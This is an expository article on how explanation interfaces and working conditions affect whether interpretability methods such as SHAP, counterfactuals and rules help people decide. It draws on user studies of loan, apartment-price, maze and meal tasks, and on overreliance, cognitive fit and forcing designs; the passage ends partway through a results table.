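# How user interfaces and real working conditions affect whether interpretability methods help

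## What explanations are, and how their usefulness is measured

Interpretability methods produce information about why an AI system gave a particular output, or about how the system works inside. Whether that information helps anyone depends on the method, and also on how a screen displays it, when it arrives and what the reader can do with it.

A bank loan officer deciding whether to approve or refuse a loan might see an AI's risk score, a 35% chance of default, with a ranked list of reasons underneath. High debt and a short time in the current job raised the score, and healthy savings lowered it. The list is an *explanation*, meaning the output of an interpretability method as a user receives it. Its form, amount, timing and controls make up the *explanation interface*.

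### Kinds of explanation

The officer's list is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores how much each input feature pushed the model towards its output. LIME and SHAP are two well-known methods of this kind. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for this case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features so that their shares add up to exactly that difference. If the average predicted risk is 20%, debt might add 12 points and the short job history 7, while savings subtract 4, which gives 35%. LIME varies the application slightly many times, records how the score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

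A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as that the model would have approved this applicant if they had owed £4,000 less. An *example-based* explanation shows similar cases, such as three earlier applicants with nearly the same income and debt, two of whom the model approved.

Researchers also read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the bank used a language model to summarise applicants' letters, such a reading might show that a pattern linked to fraud was active while the model wrote a summary that didn't mention fraud. A tool that reads or changes activations is a *white-box tool*. *Black-box tools*, such as LIME and SHAP in their general form, use only the model's inputs and outputs.

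People affected by the same bank's lending model can need different explanations of it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives three examples. A loan officer who wants to check a recommendation can look at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A refused applicant wants to know which few changes could reverse the decision. An executive cares less about single cases than about whether the model as a whole relies on sensible factors, and can get an overview of those factors from a simpler model that imitates the original.

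### From method to outcome

An explanation affects an outcome only through a chain of steps. The method produces an output, the interface displays it, the user interprets it and makes a decision, and the decision has consequences. Much technical research concerns the first step, especially whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed.

A faithful explanation can still fail at any later step. The display may show only the first three reasons when the fourth contains a data error. The officer may read "short time in current job" as a fact about what makes people default, when it is only a fact about the model. An officer who understands the list may lack the authority or time to overrule the score. An officer who does overrule it may turn away an applicant who would have repaid.

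*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found a break of this sort in an experiment with 1,250 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some could see the weights, which are a complete and faithful account of such a model, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight.

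People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped. The last case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A later experiment in the same series suggested that information overload was the reason, because the difference essentially disappeared when a note on the screen drew attention to the odd layout.

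### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of testing explanations into three levels, based on how much they involve real people and real tasks.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and measures how well a method does on it. This costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated.

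*Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would alter the output. An artificial task like this, used in place of the decision users actually face, is called a *proxy task*.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task on real data, such as loan officers deciding on actual applications. It gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended comparing the results with how much explanations written by other humans help people do the same task, which is a demanding baseline.

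They wanted each level to inform the others, so that a good score on a formal property would come to predict a benefit in practice. Few researchers have done the work this requires. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported such a test. The search would miss a paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text, so the true share is probably higher, but even a tenfold undercount would leave it at 7%. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that as a result, researchers improve measures such as faithfulness without checking whether higher scores come with any benefit to users. It proposes treating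 each formal property as a hypothesis and testing whether it predicts how well people perform a specific task.

### What studies measure

*Simulatability* is how well a user can predict what the model will do, given an explanation. In the apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured it by |*m* − *u*|, the gap between the model's prediction *m* and the participant's guess *u* of that prediction. A small gap is evidence of understanding, but the experiment showed that it does not guarantee a better decision.

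*Decision accuracy* is the share of decisions that are correct. Institutions usually care about it most, but it mixes two behaviours that an explanation can push in opposite directions. *Overreliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong. *Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right. In a decision with two options, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the user follows right advice at rate *f* and wrong advice at rate *w*, then

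accuracy = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

A study that reports only accuracy doesn't show whether people have learned to spot the AI's errors or just follow its advice more often. If an AI is right 80% of the time, and an officer follows 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, the officer's accuracy is 74%. An explanation that only makes the officer more trusting, and raises both rates by ten percentage points, increases accuracy to 80%, even though the officer now accepts more of the AI's mistakes. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation would not improve accuracy.

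Overreliance can be very common. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's advice, confidence and past accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: SHAP scores, similar applicants, counterfactuals, or an if-then rule that captured the AI's decision. The AI was wrong on three of the eight loans, and on each of those between 72% and 85% of participants followed it. Participants also rejected good advice, with 56% going against the AI on one loan where it was right but reported low confidence. Averaged over all eight loans, participants with AI advice were right about 52% of the time, close to chance. Cau and Spano deliberately made the AI's error rate in the study higher than its usual 17%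 or so, so these figures overstate how badly people would do on a typical set of loans.

*Speed* is the time a user takes per decision. It matters to an officer with forty applications to clear, because an explanation must save at least as much time as it takes to read.

The remaining common measures are *self-reports*, in which users rate their trust in the system or their satisfaction with the explanation. They are easy to collect. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles with user studies and counted how researchers had assessed the explanations themselves. Perceived usefulness came up 14 times, satisfaction 10 times and simulatability twice. Researchers sometimes measured even simulatability with a questionnaire item asking whether users believed they could give a similar explanation.

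People can rate an explanation as more useful without performing better when they use it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked 80 people to check a language model's solutions to mathematical word problems. One group saw the model's reasoning as ordinary text and the other as separate, cross-referenced steps. The second group rated the system easier to use and more useful, but it judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the group with ordinary text. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

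A stricter test compares real explanations with *placebo explanations*, which are random or irrelevant, to see whether the content of the real ones matters. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), users scored better with explanations they could act on, though in one comparison with no explanation the gain was not statistically significant. A survey of the same users would have suggested that placebo explanations were as good as actionable ones, and that neither kind was better than no explanation.

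### Isolating the explanation's contribution

An officer who sees a score with reasons receives both the AI's advice and an explanation. Comparing that officer with a colleague who has no AI measures the combined effect of the two. The *AI-only comparison* adds a group who see the advice without the explanation, so the effect of each can be measured separately. If officers are right 65% of the time alone, 75% with the score, and 76% with the score and reasons, the explanation accounts for one of the eleven percentage points gained.

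*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) shows why studies of explanations need a comparison group that gets AI advice without them. Its 300 participants each made 50 predictions, either about whether a person had a high income or about whether a defendant would reoffend. On the income task, people given AI advice and an if-then explanation were clearly more accurate than people with no AI (p < 0.001). So were people given the advice alone, and the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the advice-only group, it would have been natural to conclude, mistakenly, that explanations improve decisions. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right only about 69% of the time, neither advice nor explanations made a significant difference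 to accuracy. Explanations did not noticeably slow people down on either task.

The experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. Each group had 50 people, and accuracy typically varied by about ten points between people, so the uncertainty in the difference between two groups is roughly four points in either direction.

The AI-only comparison works only if the groups differ in nothing else. A *confound* is a difference between study conditions, other than the one under test, that could account for the result. For instance, Schröppel's structured reasoning was about three times as long as the ordinary text, so any effect on users could have come from either the length or the structure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the apartments and the model's predictions identical and varying only how they presented the model.

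A tightly controlled study can still have low *ecological validity*, meaning that its conditions differ from those in which people will apply its result. Cau and Spano's participants had little experience of approving loans and earned an extra £0.12 for each correct decision, whereas a bank's loan officers know the business and are accountable for bad loans. Such gaps are a concern because Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, that results on proxy tasks can fail to predict results on actual decisions. Yet only one of the 46 purely quantitative experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took place in the field.

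### Comparing results across studies

Studies report their results in different units, such as percentages, dollars or seconds. To compare these results, researchers use the *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group vary. If officers with explanations are right 75% of the time, officers with only the AI's advice are right 70% of the time, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5. By convention, this is a medium-sized effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average officer with explanations does better than about 69% of the officers without them.

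*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, used a version called Hedges' *g*, which corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. With ten officers in each group, an effect of 0.50 would shrink to about 0.48. Where a lower number is better, as with errors or completion time, the meta-analysis reversed the sign so that a positive value always means better performance.

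The value of *g* depends on how much a group's members vary, so the same five-point gain would give 1.0 instead of 0.5 in a group that varied half as much. An equal *g* for speed and for accuracy also doesn't show which gain is worth more to a bank. Pooling experiments raises the problem of comparison groups again. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working without AI in experiments where the AI gave explanations. That baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, and those experiments may also have differed from the rest in their tasks and systems.

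## How the form of display changes what people understand

SHAP outputs a list of numbers, and someone has to decide how to show them to a loan officer. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on this problem, treats generating an explanation and presenting it as separate stages of design. It found that developers often give the presentation less attention.

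### Choices a designer makes

The designer chooses how many features to show. If a model uses fifty features and the screen shows the top five, the other forty-five may together matter more than any feature on the screen. The designer also chooses whether to present the features as numbers, bars or sentences, and in what order. Sorting by size puts the main reason at the top, while keeping the order of the application form makes it easier to compare two applicants.

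A plus sign can mean that a feature raises the risk of default or that it supports the AI's recommendation. Cau and Spano used the second meaning in their loan experiment, and showed contributions towards approval in green and those towards rejection in purple. With this convention, large savings get a plus when the AI recommends approval and a minus when it recommends rejection, although they favour the applicant in both cases.

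Scores also depend on what the method compares the applicant with. If the average predicted risk is 20%, the SHAP scores of an applicant with a 35% risk add up to 15 percentage points. If the bank compared the same person only with people seeking large loans, and their average risk were 30%, the scores would add up to 5 percentage points. The score for debt would probably shrink, because most people in that group owe a lot too.

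### Three displays of the same five scores

Suppose the model also considers a missed payment and home ownership, and that their scores cancel out, so the applicant's risk is still 35%. A table might show the five scores like this:

| Feature | Effect on predicted risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| High debt | +12 |
| Short time in current job | +7 |
| Savings | −4 |
| Missed payment last year | +3 |
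| Owns a home | −3 |

A reader could wrongly conclude that paying off the debt would lower the applicant's risk by 12 points. The score measures a difference from the average applicant, who probably has some debt too, and changing the debt might also change the other scores. The table also leaves out the 20% average, so a reader who adds up the column might mistake the 15% total for the applicant's risk.

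A bar chart might look like this:

```
                        lowers risk | raises risk
High debt                           |████████████
Short time in current job           |███████
Savings                         ████|
Missed payment last year            |███
Owns a home                      ███|
```

The chart clearly shows that debt matters most, but it has no scale. If the software stretches the longest bar to fill the space, a debt score of 2 points for another applicant would look just as large. An officer comparing the two charts could wrongly conclude that debt mattered equally in both cases.

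A written explanation might read, "The model gave this applicant a high risk score mainly because of high debt and a short time in the current job." A reader could infer that nothing counted in the applicant's favour, although savings and home ownership together lowered the risk by 7 points, as much as the short job history raised it. The sentence also leaves out that debt mattered almost twice as much as job history, and the word "high" adds a judgement that is not in the scores.

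### How data scientists misread standard plots

People who build models for a living make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for examining it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so software can plot each feature's effect as a curve.

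The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless software might do when ages are missing. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One participant couldn't explain the spike but decided that it made sense because the plot clearly showed it. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Many also didn't notice that the plots had different axis ranges, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed.

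In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis on each plot represented. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of answers were accurate and 16.4% were partly accurate. Another 23.4% repeated the axis title, and the remaining 54.6% showed no understanding. People often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. For plots that summarised the whole model, only 1.9% of answers were accurate. This is a harsh test, since a person may be able to pick out the most important feature without being able to define the score.

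About half of the respondents saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real plots, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought it was for deployment.

People who used GAM plots answered questions about them more accurately than people who used SHAP plots, and found the work less demanding. The design of the plots may not be the only reason, because the two tools explained different models.

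### Matching the display to the task

Whether bars or numbers work better depends on what the reader needs to find out. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed this idea in 1991 as *cognitive fit theory*, after earlier comparisons of graphs and tables had given inconsistent results. According to the theory, graphs suit *spatial* tasks, which involve relationships such as trends and relative sizes, and tables suit *symbolic* tasks, which involve exact values.

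This is because people solve a problem using a mental representation of it, which they build from both the display and the task. When the two match, there is "no need to transform the mental representation", according to Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*. When they don't, the reader has to convert one form into the other, which takes effort and can introduce errors. For example, a loan officer can see which reason mattered most by comparing the lengths of bars, but an officer who must refer every case in which debt added more than 10 points needs the number, and would have to estimate it from a bar.

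Vessey and Dennis Galletta tested the theory by showing people a year of deposits and withdrawals as either a graph or a table and giving them either a spatial or a symbolic task. *Decision making with visualizations*, a review of how people use charts to decide, reproduces both displays. Participants tended to prefer tables. Vessey and Galletta concluded that designers should study the task instead of giving managers whichever display they prefer.

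Later work extended the theory to maps. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (Dennis and Carte, 1998), people decided faster and more accurately with a map than with a table when the task depended on which areas bordered each other. When it didn't, they were still faster with the map but less accurate.

The theory doesn't predict how large the benefit of a good match will be. Umanath and Vessey (1991), in *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, found no significant difference between graphs and tables when people had more information to process. Both did worse than schematic faces, drawings whose features represent the data. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an experiment with industrial tasks, people used either a chatbot or a visual dashboard. On a simple task that should have suited the dashboard, they were faster with the chatbot and reported less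 mental effort. Operating the dashboard may have taken more effort than its better match to the task saved. The chatbot's advantage shrank as tasks became more complex.

### How much of the model to show

The apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues shows that the same information can help with one task and hinder another. When the model used two features, people who saw its weights guessed its predictions with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 for people who did not see them. When it used eight features, seeing the weights didn't help, and the average error was $261,000 with them and $239,000 without.

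For the invented apartment with three bathrooms, the groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms was less obviously odd, and neither experiment found a significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price for it.

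Information overload is one possible reason. Another is *anchoring*, in which a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Participants first guessed the model's price, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who saw the two weights guessed the model's price more accurately, so the number on their screen was closer to the model's inflated price.

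The later experiment with the on-screen note, which had 800 participants, also removed the guessing step. Without the note, people who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The note's effect is consistent with information overload but doesn't prove it, because the note would have helped anyone who had missed the odd layout for any reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases and hide a model's weights until users ask for them.

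The amount of detail on a screen depends on more than the number of features. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which proposes a model of how people understand explanations, uses *legibility* to mean how clearly a reader can perceive the parts of an explanation, which font size and contrast can affect. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) studied how 57 people perceived the curves that GAMs produce. They used the number of kinks, the points where a curve switches between rising and falling, to predict how much mental effort a plot would demand. A designer could use such a formula to spot difficult plots before testing them with people, but it doesn't predict whether people will read the plots correctly.

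People in different jobs want different amounts of detail. In *Designing effective explainable AI*, Maathuis and colleagues (2026) asked people who worked on business credit or car-insurance fraud to evaluate several designs. These workers tended to prefer concise visual explanations, such as a few rules or a plot of the applicant's risk beside similar cases. Compliance officers, consultants and developers often wanted more complete technical information. The sample was small, and the study collected opinions. Vessey and Galletta's conclusion implies that opinions may be a poor guide to which display leads to better decisions.

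### Rules compared with weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two forms of explanation for the same AI. Their 340 participants learned to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, based on six features. Some saw *weights*, which they could multiply by the feature values and add up. Others saw *rules* in a decision tree, which might test whether a wine's alcohol content was above 11% and then branch to another test. A third group saw a mixture. Each explanation matched the AI's classifications in 90% of cases. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to rely on memory in others.

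With the rules on the screen, participants correctly predicted the AI's answer 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. From memory, they were correct 63.9% of the time for both. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on the screen.

The better form depended on the data. For mushrooms, people who could see the rules did better than people who could see the weights (78.7% against 65.6%). For wines, people who remembered the weights did better than people who remembered the rules (72.3% against 63.9%). A likely reason is that a weighted sum describes fairly well how a wine's features relate to its quality, whereas the mushroom data had more complicated patterns.

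The researchers also asked participants to change one feature to reverse the AI's answer. For wines, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the success rates did not differ significantly.

Using six weights instead of three, or a deeper tree, made no significant difference to accuracy. The apartment experiment may have had a different result because it tested a wider range, from two features to eight. The researchers had also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, nearly half of those screened, so the remaining participants were probably better than average at handling a complicated display.

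To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer simulation of how people read weights and rules. They based it on 24 students who described their reasoning aloud. Some students with weights did rough arithmetic. Others looked at bars showing how high each feature value was and remembered only whether each feature counted for or against an answer. Students with rules followed the branches of the tree.

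For weights, the simulation measures how clearly the features point to one answer:

*e* = |Σ *wᵣxᵣ*| / Σ |*wᵣxᵣ*|

Here *xᵣ* is the value of feature *r* and *wᵣ* is its weight, so *wᵣxᵣ* is the feature's contribution. If all the contributions have the same sign, *e* is 1. If they nearly cancel out, *e* is close to 0. Suppose an officer used the five loan scores to judge whether the applicant's predicted risk was above average. The scores add up to 15 and their absolute values add up to 29, so *e* is 15/29, or about 0.52. When *e* is lower, the simulated reader takes longer and makes more mistakes.

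The simulation also represents memory and effort. A remembered weight or branch becomes harder to recall the longer it goes unused. To follow a tree from memory, a reader must recall several features and thresholds in the right order, which helps explain why people did worse once the rules were off the screen. The simulation learns to choose strategies with a high value of

*V* = *U* − *γT*

where *U* is the chance of success, *T* is the expected time and *γ* is how much the reader cares about saving time. In the simulation of the group that saw both forms, following the tree was the most common strategy, even for wines, where judging by weights was slightly more accurate. Following the tree took about 9 seconds, compared with 11 for weights.

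The simulation's accuracy in predicting the AI's answers was typically within about 2 percentage points of the human average for each combination of data, explanation and memory condition. On the task of reversing the answer, the typical gap was 5.5 points. Rawshan and colleagues had fitted the simulation to each participant's responses, so this agreement doesn't show that the simulation could predict how people would read a new kind of display.

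### Where the format made little or no difference

Some experiments found that the format barely mattered. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a technique that searches for good settings using the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Participants received a visual explanation, a set of rules or a description in ordinary language. The three formats worked about equally well, and all were better than no explanation. Each group also did the task without an explanation as a baseline, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

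*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that written explanations significantly improved performance, while a graphical breakdown of the AI's decision left some users unsure whether to change their answers. But the written explanations gave detailed reasoning, so their advantage may have come from their content rather than their format.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of explanation. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, SHAP bar charts did not improve accuracy compared with the AI's advice alone or with other types of explanation. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand but made more accurate decisions with them, mainly because they followed the AI more often when it was right. A counterfactual contains different information from a bar chart, so this result can't show which way of drawing the same scores is better. When researchers pool many studies, the type of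 explanation alone does not account for the differences in results.

An average can also hide differences between tasks. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) compared three formats in an experiment with 240 people: a graph of how variables are connected, a direct written explanation and a story. The story's effect varied from task to task. Of the participants' ratings, it most consistently affected how present they felt in the situation. In a separate study, 24 people who could switch freely between the formats used them for different parts of their reasoning. The paper recommends giving readers the information they lack at each point, instead of looking for one format that works best for everyone.

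## Whether people check the AI's advice, and how timing affects it

A loan officer can understand an explanation and still not use it to check the AI's advice. Working through five scores takes far more effort than accepting the recommendation. If the officer trusts the AI more just because it gave reasons, the explanation will increase agreement with both right and wrong advice.

### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

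Many explanations give only the reasons for the AI's answer. If a model wrongly rates an applicant as safe, the explanation might still list large savings and a long time in the same job first, which are usually good reasons. To spot the mistake, the officer has to know what is missing from the list, or why these reasons don't apply here.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely analyse each explanation an AI gives. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

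Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured the effect on decisions. In earlier experiments, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the participants. In one of them, people could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, they become more accurate just by following it more often.

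Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants either worked alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, or saw both of these and an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text that supported the AI's answer for reviews, and a short written argument for logic questions. People judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

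On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining that answer. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. But adding the highlights made no significant difference, and the result was the same on the other two tasks.

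These averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, a small gain in accuracy on those could offset a much larger drop on the other eight.

Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found those particular reviews easy, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and learned to ignore it.

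The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Some may have suspected a mistake without knowing the right answer. Highlights a person chose did no better than highlights from LIME. When participants described how they used the AI, only about 5% of those who saw explanations mentioned using them to check its reasoning.

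### The cost of checking

People may skip this check because it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of their options, often without being aware of it. They can do the task alone, check the AI's advice, or accept it unchecked, which is easiest but risks a mistake. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

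Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to assess an application from scratch. If checking the AI's explanation takes nine minutes, it saves almost no time, and an officer in a hurry will probably accept the AI's score without checking. If checking takes one minute and reliably exposes mistakes, it becomes the best option. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took almost as long as doing the task unaided. To check an AI's breakdown of the calories in a meal, for example, a person has to estimate the calories in each ingredient, which is about as much work as estimating the total.

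They tested this account with mazes, because they could control how hard a maze was to solve and how hard an explanation was to check. Across five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI. In the main task, they had to find which of four exits was the true one, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

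The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Highlighted paths made no difference to overreliance on a 10 × 10 grid, which people could easily solve themselves, but reduced it on a 50 × 50 grid, which took much more effort to solve unaided. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on a 25 × 25 grid but did not find one.

In the second experiment, some people saw the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The content was the same, but checking it took more effort because readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves. As a result, on the two larger grids, they overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the highlights did, and no less than people who had no explanation.

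The third experiment made mistakes even easier to see by colouring the path blue after the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI's wrong advice. Each met about three wrong suggestions, so the 0% rate is based on only about 45 decisions. The researchers treated this experiment as exploratory and did not register a prediction in advance.

The last two experiments looked at benefits. When a correct answer on a large maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people overrelied less on the AI, both with and without highlighted paths. In the fifth experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlights on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. The 100 credits were worth ten cents at most, but the choices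 fit the idea that people value an explanation for the effort it saves.

The mazes were a favourable test for explanations because each had one right answer and every wrong path contained a visible error. A real model can give accurate reasons for a wrong answer, and its user may have no such visible error to look for.

### When an explanation lets people verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) generalize from this difference, arguing that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness, because even a perfect description of how a model reached its answer may not show whether the answer is right.

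They illustrate the point with two questions that an AI might answer by highlighting text. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is enough to verify the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might answer "yes" and highlight praise for the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that.

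Whether an explanation helps people check the AI's answer also depends on the task. A highlighted path shows that a maze has a way out. If the question were which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit would not verify the answer, because another might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit, but they did not test this.

When people can verify answers, even a poor AI is useful. Suppose that someone always recognises whether the AI is right, accepts its answer if so, and otherwise solves the problem alone. Then

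accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the problems the AI gets wrong. With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, a person with an *h* of 80% would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tests of explanations. In their judgement, the explanations in 24 of them did not allow verification, and none of those tests clearly produced complementary performance, meaning that people with the AI did better than either alone. In the other five, including the maze experiments, the explanations did allow verification, and performance was complementary. This pattern depends on how Fok and Weld classified each test, and at least one entry is open to dispute. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed one of the five successes, a quiz experiment, among studies with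 no complementary performance.

A loan officer can't verify a recommendation this way, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. At best, the explanation may expose a flaw, such as a wrong income figure. Even then the recommendation could be right for other reasons, so the officer still has to assess the application from scratch.

This uncertainty also makes overreliance harder to measure. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the AI recommends approving both, and the officer does so, but only one applicant repays. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in one case and overrelied on it in the other, although nothing distinguished the two at the time. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer had good reason to expect the AI to do better on such cases.

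### When the advice appears

If checking can't be made cheap, a designer can still make it harder to accept advice without thinking. One way is to change when the advice appears, or to leave out the recommendation altogether. For a loan officer, the main options might work like this:

| Design | What the officer does | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Opens the application and immediately sees the AI's recommendation and reasons | The recommendation shapes how the officer reads the application |
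| Own judgement first | Records a decision, then sees the recommendation and can change the decision | The officer may cling to the first decision, and each case may take longer |
| Advice on request | Assesses the application and clicks to see the recommendation if needed | The officer may click straight away, or never |
| Forced delay | Waits, perhaps for 30 seconds, before the recommendation appears | Easy cases take longer than they need to |
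| Evidence without a recommendation | Sees reasons for and against approval, then decides | Weighing the evidence takes effort |

Experiments most commonly show people the AI's advice first, which invites anchoring. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this made independent judgement almost impossible in their study, because the AI's answer and highlights were on the screen before people began to read. For the logic questions, they put the AI's advice in a separate panel. Participants more often reported using that advice to check an answer they had already reached, although the harder task may also have encouraged this.

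The other designs aim to make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call interventions that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions *cognitive forcing functions*. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs and reported results from 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested substitutions and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar the flavour would be. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one.

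Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others chose first and could then change their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they picked the right ingredient to replace.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
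| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

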